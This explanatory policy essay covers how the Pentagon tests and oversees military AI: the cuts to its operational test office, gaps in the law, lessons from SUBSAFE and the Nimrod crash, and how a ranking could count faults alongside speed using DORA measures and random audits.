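| Authorized civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Other accounts of the same review put the number of posts before the cuts at 126, perhaps because they count different groups of staff.

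The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The staff cuts explain only part of this drop. GAO also cites finished tests, canceled programs, mergers and the office's own judgment that some programs no longer needed oversight, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). But staffing fell faster than the number of programs, so the number of programs per civilian post rose from about 3.0 before the cuts to 3.8 in early 2026, without counting the lost contractors.

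The staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they had more programs than before, or programs in fields they did not know well, such as electronic warfare. They also lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor managed the database. They warned that weapons could now reach troops with undocumented faults. GAO reported this as a risk and did not identify a weapon that had reached troops this way. It made no formal recommendations, and the office was still studying its own staffing needs in June.

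The office's work has also become harder for outsiders to follow. In the summer of 2026 it removed its annual reports, including old ones, from public view. An official said adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That concern is reasonable for new technical details, but much less so for reports that anyone could have copied years ago. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross pointed out in a letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) that the law requires an unclassified version free of distribution controls.

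### AI that the office need not oversee

The law requires the test office to oversee programs that cost more than $525 million to develop, in 2020 dollars, or more than $3 billion to buy. The defense secretary or the office's director can add others. These thresholds suit warships and fighter jets, but an AI system that costs far less can influence thousands of strikes. In mid-2025 the AI office gave four companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, so each contract on its own falls below both thresholds.

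| AI system | Must the test office oversee it? |
|---|---|
| Software inside a major weapons program | Yes, as part of the program |
| Prototype on a fast-track route | Only if it qualifies as a major program or an official adds it |
| Commercial chatbot or planning aid below the thresholds | Only if an official adds it |
| New model in a system already in use | The law sets no new checkpoint for it |

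The second row covers a growing share of purchases. The Pentagon had roughly 110 efforts on its main fast-track route in February 2026, and the test office oversaw 15 of them. Some of the test office's staff feared that the military services would use the route to avoid tests. GAO asked whether Congress should add programs on this route to the office's legal mandate.

The problem in the last row comes from the form of the law rather than its thresholds. Congress put the checkpoint between small-scale and full production, when the Pentagon decides whether to commit most of the money for a weapon. Software has no such stage, because once a targeting model works at one headquarters, an office can copy it to ten more in an afternoon.

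The Pentagon's own rules go further than the law. Its instruction on operational testing also covers systems bought by nonstandard routes. Six months before the cuts, the test office issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. But the Barrier Removal Board can waive these rules.

### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought that a pipe joint had probably failed in the engine room, that seawater had damaged electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor, and that the crew could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface. Bruce Rule, a retired Navy acoustics analyst, later argued from underwater recordings that an electrical failure came first.

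Whichever came first, the shipyard had received a warning about the joints. The *Thresher* had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last overhaul, workers checked 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, testing only as far as they could without delaying the ship. About 14% of those were substandard. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a House committee in 2003 that, at this rate, more than 400 joints might have been defective.

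The Navy set up its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, within two months. It covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out or bring the boat back to the surface after flooding. For each of those parts, the builder must produce evidence that someone else can verify, such as a weld inspection or the test record of a batch of steel. The Navy must certify that evidence before a new submarine can begin sea trials. The certificate can lapse if workers later open a certified pipe or replace a valve. They must then record the work and prove the part sound again before the submarine returns to unrestricted service.

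Three groups share the authority. The program manager controls the budget and schedule but may choose only among designs that an independent engineering authority has found acceptable. A separate safety office checks that everyone has followed the rules. A manager who is running late can pick the cheapest acceptable valve but cannot approve an unacceptable one. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, describes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) how the Navy audits each submarine's records and the shipyards and contractors that produce them. Shipyard staff help audit other sites and headquarters.

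The program was about two decades old when a series of lapses in the early 1980s led the Navy to review it. The Navy did not create a separate office for submarine safety and quality until 1985. Auditors also cannot catch everything. A metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls for about 30 years, until 2017. No submarine is known to have failed because of the castings, but the Navy had to spend time and money making sure the affected boats were safe.

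The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. It has lost one since, the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men. The Navy had postponed some of that boat's safety work and had not certified it under SUBSAFE, so no submarine with that certification has been lost.

That record is less conclusive than it seems. Most of the early losses were primitive boats built before 1945. Between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, the Navy lost only three submarines: one after a battery fire, one in a collision, and the *Thresher*. A fair comparison should probably leave out the *Thresher*, because a program that begins just after a disaster will tend to look good. That leaves two losses in about 18 years before SUBSAFE and one in 63 years since. Even if the yearly risk had never changed, there would be about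 a one in eight chance of at least two of the three losses falling in the earlier period. Rules against flooding would also have done little to prevent the battery fire or the collision.

Steel, welding, navigation and crew training also improved, and the fleet eventually shrank. Britain, under different rules, has not lost a submarine at sea since 1951. The case for SUBSAFE therefore depends more on how it works than on the number of losses. It forces yards to find and fix the kind of bad joint that the *Thresher*'s yard left in place to avoid a delay. This has very likely saved lives, though nobody can say how many.

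### Nimrod and the Military Aviation Authority

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refueling in flight. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot air pipe. Engineers had hurriedly fitted the refueling equipment in 1982 for the Falklands War, and the air force made it permanent seven years later without anyone recognizing the danger.

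The British government asked a lawyer, Charles Haddon-Cave, to find out why. His *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that the Ministry of Defence had missed a good chance to find the fault. Between 2001 and 2005 the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the Nimrod's safety case, a document meant to show with evidence that an aircraft is safe to fly. BAE handed it over with 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified, and the ministry's project team and its outside adviser accepted it. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, and treated the exercise as paperwork.

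Haddon-Cave traced part of that attitude to a savings target. From 2000 the head of military logistics required a 20% cut in costs within five years, while the ministry repeatedly merged and reorganized the offices that looked after aircraft. A former senior air force officer told the review that in the 1990s an engineer had to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 someone who wanted to get ahead had to be "on top of your budget". Haddon-Cave judged that airworthiness had suffered because of "cuts, change, dilution and distraction".

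This closely fits the multitask model, since superiors could measure savings every quarter but not a fire that had not yet happened. It does not prove that the aircraft would have survived without the target. The design fault was decades old, and earlier, better-funded engineers had also missed it.

The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010 on Haddon-Cave's recommendation. The authority writes the safety rules for military flying, certifies new types of aircraft, audits the organizations that fly and maintain them, and can restrict or withdraw their approvals. It is part of the ministry but separate from the units that buy and fly the aircraft. Under its rules, named senior officers known as duty holders are personally accountable for the risk to life in their fleets. If they cannot reduce a risk to a tolerable level, they must stop the flying or refer the matter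 to a superior.

It is hard to tell whether British military flying has become safer as a result, because fatal crashes are too rare and too varied. Some have happened since 2010, including a collision between two Tornado jets in 2012. The authority has also had to deal with systems that the old rules did not fit well. The British Army expected its Watchkeeper surveillance drone in 2010 but did not get clearance to fly it in service until 2014, because of technical problems and the work of certifying it. Certification did not prevent at least five Watchkeepers from then crashing by 2018, although nobody was aboard them, and the delay had left the Army without the drone for years longer than it expected.

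### What could carry over to AI

The most obvious difference between AI and submarines is that AI changes faster. A submarine keeps roughly the same hull and pipes for 30 years, so a careful inspection stays useful for a long time. A vendor may replace an AI model every month. If 50 targeting and weapons systems each received a new model every month and each review took ten staff-days, the reviews would occupy 25 people full time. That is more than half the number of civilian posts the test office had in January 2026.

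Engineers also understand why a joint leaks and can inspect it directly, but they often cannot identify the part of a model that makes it mistake a tractor for a tank. DOT&E has acknowledged that dedicated operational tests alone cannot handle the complexity of software and AI, and it wants data from a system's whole life, including its early use. An AI certificate would therefore describe only tested behavior under listed conditions, which is weaker assurance than a weld record. But AI errors are far more common than sinkings, so an authority that checked a sample of labels each month could learn within a year whether certification was reducing errors, while the Navy has waited six decades for clear evidence from its loss record.

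SUBSAFE's narrow scope is probably its easiest feature to copy. An AI authority could certify only the functions where an error might kill someone, such as identifying targets, releasing weapons and shutting the system down, and exempt functions such as summarizing meetings. This would address part of Kendall's complaint about expanding duties. It would also cover targeting programs that fall below the test office's cost thresholds.

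The rule that a change reopens the certificate could carry over too, with some adjustment to allow faster updates. The US Food and Drug Administration does something similar for medical AI. A manufacturer can get advance approval for a plan that lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and what results they must achieve. It can then release those changes without a new application. For a military vehicle detector, the plan might cover retraining on more pictures from the same camera. A different camera, a new region or a switch from advising officers to guiding a weapon would need a new decision.

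If the powers were separated, the leader of an AI project would still control its schedule but could not lower its safety requirements. The AI office currently handles both speed and responsible use. Moving the power to certify systems elsewhere would not require a large new agency, because the test office could hold it for the riskiest systems if it had the staff and Congress gave it the authority. A named commander could also be accountable for each system in use, like a British duty holder.

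An authority with a veto may be too cautious, because its officials will be blamed for approving a system that fails and kills someone, but seldom for delaying a useful one. Congress could limit this by giving the authority a fixed period, say 15 working days for a planned update, to approve a system, restrict it or explain in writing what is missing. The defense secretary could overrule a refusal in an emergency, but would have to sign the decision, give it an end date and send it to Congress. This rule would have allowed the rapid fielding of mine-resistant trucks in 2007 while making the secretary responsible for the risk.

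The authority also needs protection from the people it can refuse. Hegseth cut the test office by memo in a day, and Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its work. But how much is enough is open to argument, and the office had not finished its staffing study when GAO reported. A legal minimum number of posts, or a rule that the secretary must notify Congress 60 days before cutting posts, would be cruder but much easier to enforce. SUBSAFE has survived for 63 years and the Military Aviation Authority for 16, both inside the organizations they regulate, so a body need not be outside the military to keep its power. But both were created after disasters that their superiors could not ignore, and the Navy still teaches its submarine workers about the *Thresher* every year.

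## Building a scoreboard that counts speed and safety together

An independent authority can stop an unsafe system, but project leaders would still compete in a monthly ranking that rewards speed. The ranking could count failures too. Commercial software teams have tried this for more than a decade, mostly with measures from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research program that grew out of surveys begun in 2013 and joined Google in 2018.

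### The DORA measures

DORA began with four measures. The two for speed are how often a team releases software and how long finished code takes to reach users. The two for stability are the share of changes that cause a failure and how long the team takes to restore service. A team that releases 50 changes in a month and has to undo four of them has a failure rate of 8%.

In 2024 DORA added the rework rate, the share of a team's releases that were unplanned and made because of an incident. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) explains that this metric is meant to catch defects that reach users without causing an immediate failure.

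The figures come mainly from DORA's annual survey. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people in more than 100 countries in June and July 2025. The researchers recruited them through blogs, email and social media, and added a panel to reach people those channels tend to miss, so the sample was not random. Respondents estimated their own teams' performance, and about 38% thought that more than 16% of their changes degraded the service.

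DORA is best known for finding that speed and stability usually rise together. Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, writes that the two "are not tradeoffs" and that the best teams do well on every measure. In 2025, two groups that together made up 40% of respondents were both fast and stable.

There have always been exceptions. In the first study, in 2014, the failure rate did not move with the other three measures (Harvey, 2026, *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*). In 2024, the "medium" group had a lower failure rate than the faster "high" group (RedMonk, 2024). In 2025, 15% of respondents belonged to teams that did good, stable work slowly. DORA also now counts recovery time as part of speed, but from 2015 it had counted it as part of stability. Some of the older evidence may therefore show that fast teams repair failures quickly, rather than that they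 have fewer failures.

Even a strong correlation between speed and stability across teams would not predict what happens when a superior orders one team to hurry. Teams with automated tests and small, frequent changes tend to be both fast and stable. For a team without them, the easiest way to double its releases is to check each one less. Harvey warns against turning the measures into goals, against comparing very different applications, and against using the figures to compete. The Pentagon's monthly ranking of AI projects comes close to doing all three.

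### What AI did to speed and stability

AI has tested DORA's finding because it lets teams write code much faster without necessarily checking it better. In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in speed and a 7.2% rise in instability. In the 2025 survey, 90% of respondents used AI at work, and greater adoption was associated with higher speed but still with more instability. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that this was no surprise because there is always pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

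DORA tested the argument that instability matters less if AI also speeds up repairs, and found no evidence for it. Instability harmed products and contributed to staff burnout as much where people used AI heavily as where they used it less.

A later DORA report, on the financial return from AI, has similar findings. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) reports that AI adoption was accompanied by nearly 60% more incidents a month and 242% more incidents per pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The two figures probably come from different data, because a team with both increases would have to be proposing less than half as many changes as before, which is unlikely. In the report's financial model, the failure rate rises only from 5% to 6%, but a team that also doubles its output from 100 changes to 200 will have 12 failures instead of five. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than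 Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that AI increased Spotify's output by that much and that the company reviewed its quality and reliability controls.

Most of these findings rely on people's reports about their own work. DORA's AI adoption score includes how much respondents trust AI, so an enthusiast may rate both AI and the team that uses it highly. Computer logs can show different results. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* draws on the vendor's own logs, in which AI users merged 98% more pull requests while their organizations' delivery figures stayed flat.

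Self-reports can also swing widely from year to year. In a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The models improved in that time, so the drop probably reflects changed expectations or a different mix of respondents more than worse tools. *A Survey of DevOps Concepts and Challenges* (2019) cites a sensible recommendation from Nicole Forsgren, one of DORA's founders, and Mik Kersten to use surveys and system data together.

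### Why unsafe behavior is harder to count

A failed software release is usually obvious. Users see an error page, an alarm goes off, and engineers suspect the latest change and restore the previous version. DORA counts a release as a failed change only if it needs immediate intervention, so its definition depends on failures being this visible.

A vehicle detector that labels a bus as a missile launcher keeps running without triggering an alarm, and the team behind it could still score perfectly on DORA's measures that month. The rework rate would reflect the error only if someone noticed and reported it and the team released a fix. The error may also appear months after the last update, when snow falls or the unit moves to another region, so there may be no recent change to suspect.

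Recovery also differs between commercial software and military AI. DORA found that organizations with good shared tools for releasing software performed better despite more instability, and suggested that people take more risks when recovery is "fast and cheap". That is reasonable for a music app, but a missile strike can't be undone. A scoreboard for military AI therefore has to count faults found by deliberately looking for them, as well as those that are obvious without a search.

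### Four ways to score two programs

Suppose Program A fields ten systems in a month, three of them tested, and four of the ten turn out to have a serious fault. Program B fields six systems, all tested, and one has a serious fault. Program A ranks first if we count only the systems fielded.

A designer could include the faults in at least four ways. A weighted index combines speed and faults into one score, here one point for each system minus a penalty for each fault. Paired measures show the two figures side by side. A safety threshold gives a program no credit for speed until it meets a minimum standard. In a random audit, inspectors examine a random sample of the systems and correct the reported figures before anyone calculates a score.

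The last column of the table shows what happens if A hides three of its four faults.

| Design | All faults reported | Three of A's faults hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Count of systems | A first, 10 to 6 | A first, 10 to 6 |
| Index, 1 point off per fault | A first, 6 to 5 | A first, 9 to 5 |
| Index, 2 points off per fault | B first, 4 to 2 | A first, 8 to 4 |
| Paired measures | A faster; B has fewer faults per system (0.17 to 0.40) | A faster, with fewer faults per system (0.10 to 0.17) |
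| Threshold: at most 1 fault per 5 systems | Only B qualifies | Both qualify; A first, 10 to 6 |
| Threshold: only tested systems count | B first, 6 to 3 | B first, 6 to 3 |
| Audit of 3 systems per program, then the 2-point index | B first, 4 to 2 | B first if inspectors find a hidden fault; otherwise A |

**Weighted index.** As with the hamlet ratings, the result depends on the weights. A ranks above B if each fault deducts less than 1⅓ points, and below B if it deducts more. DORA faced a similar choice in 2024 and ranked a fast group with more failures above a slower group with fewer, according to DX (2024). A program can also game an index with easy work. At two points per fault, A could overtake B by fielding three harmless form-filling assistants, without repairing any faults. There is good evidence that weights change rankings, but little evidence that an index makes people more careful.

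Paired measures make the trade-off between speed and safety visible, and they have the longest record in software. DORA's researchers still favor them. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026), a critique of leaderboards for AI use, recommends adding the cost of each accepted change and the amount of rework to the usual measures. But DORA's measures are meant to help a team improve its own work, and that experience may not carry over to offices competing for money. A program can game the pair by calling a serious fault minor, and a busy official may read only the first number.

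Google has used a form of safety threshold to run its online services. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016) calls it an error budget. If a service promises to work 99.9% of the time, it may fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, engineers stop releasing new features until it is reliable again. This gives developers who want to release quickly a reason to care about failures. The evidence comes from one company's experience rather than an experiment, and it concerns outages, which Google can measure to the second.

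A fault threshold is only as reliable as the fault count. It also gives programs no reason to do better than the minimum, and they may bunch just inside the limit, as English hospitals did with their waiting times. Counting only tested systems works better in this example, because hiding faults doesn't help A. But A could put its other seven systems through an hour's trial, call them tested and win ten to six. The standard therefore has to specify the conditions and number of trials, and an outsider has to confirm that the trials took place.

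**Random audit.** If inspectors examine three of A's ten systems at random, they have a 71% chance of picking at least one of the three with a hidden fault. If they examine five, the chance is 92%. Finding a fault would justify inspecting all ten. These figures assume that inspectors always recognize a fault in a system they examine. If they recognize only half, an audit of three systems finds a fault about 40% of the time.

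The best evidence that audits change behavior comes from *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), economist Benjamin Olken's study of more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, run with the government there. Some villages learned in advance that they would definitely be audited, while the others faced the usual chance of about 4%. Engineers then dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what they had really cost. Guaranteed audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, but officials adapted by giving more of the project jobs to their relatives. A small chance of inspection would probably have a weaker effect than the guaranteed audits Olken tested. AI programs might adapt too, for example by preparing carefully if they learn which systems the auditors have chosen.

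### Why the formula is not enough

Once A has hidden three faults, no penalty can put B first, however it is weighted. Both programs report one fault, so any penalty lowers their scores equally, and A has fielded more systems. Paired measures do even worse, because A now appears both faster and safer.

Program A can get this advantage without lying. It tested only three systems, so it might never find the other faults, and its report would look the same as if it had hidden them. If the scoreboard counted faults that Program B found and repaired before fielding, B's thoroughness could worsen its score. A fair scoreboard should count only faults in systems already in use, and the same inspectors should look for them in every program.

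Even accurate figures for a single month can mislead. If five faults were spread at random among the 16 systems, A's ten systems would have at least four of them about 35% of the time, so although A's record looks much worse than B's, it could easily be bad luck. Combining six months of results would make the comparison fairer, but it would delay a warning about a program that really is careless.

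For the Pentagon, the most practical approach is probably to count only properly tested systems, show the fault rate next to that count, and audit a random sample of systems. The audits should check test records as well as faults, because a program that can no longer gain by hiding faults may exaggerate its testing instead. Auditors could examine more of the systems that might kill someone and very few office chatbots.

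### What Congress asked for in 2021

Congress ordered the Pentagon to set AI metrics four years before Hegseth did. The idea came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to study the technology. Nextgov's *Senate Bill Would Require New Metrics to Fuse Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that the Pentagon apparently had no explicit baselines or metrics for its AI work at the time. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, said that adversaries were building AI into their forces and "we need to do the same".

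Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate's *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Metrics Act of 2021* (2021) on 30 September. It would have given the defense secretary 180 days to review where the Pentagon could use AI and to set objectives and metrics for its "incorporation" into platforms, processes and operations. The bill never left committee, according to LegiScan's *US SB2904* (2021), but Congress enacted nearly the same text in the defense act for fiscal year 2022. AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 226* reproduces the enacted version.

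Congress also asked mainly about adoption in Section 226, which covers staffing, modernization, exercises, logistics and business functions such as health care and real estate. Its only mention of testing tells the secretary to assess how much the Pentagon invests in testing AI. It does not require the secretary to assess how often AI systems fail or how many the Pentagon tests before fielding them. Its provision on exercises requires metrics for how far exercises integrate AI, which is close to what Hegseth later backed with budget reviews.

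A separate bill, summarized in BillTrack50's *Digital Defense Leadership Act*, would have required the same kind of metrics. The next year's defense act gave a similar task to the commandant of the Coast Guard, according to AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 11227*.

It is unclear what the Pentagon produced in response to section 226, or whether it sent Congress the required report on its findings and metrics, due within 120 days of finishing the review. In its November 2023 strategy, the Pentagon promised indicators based on outcomes, and guidance in 2024 described how officials would develop and review them. GAO considered this enough to close its 2022 recommendation on the subject.

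Congress could close the gap in section 226 with a short amendment requiring the Pentagon to report how many of the AI systems it fielded had first passed an operational test and how many later showed a serious fault. The amendment could also require GAO to check a random sample of the answers.
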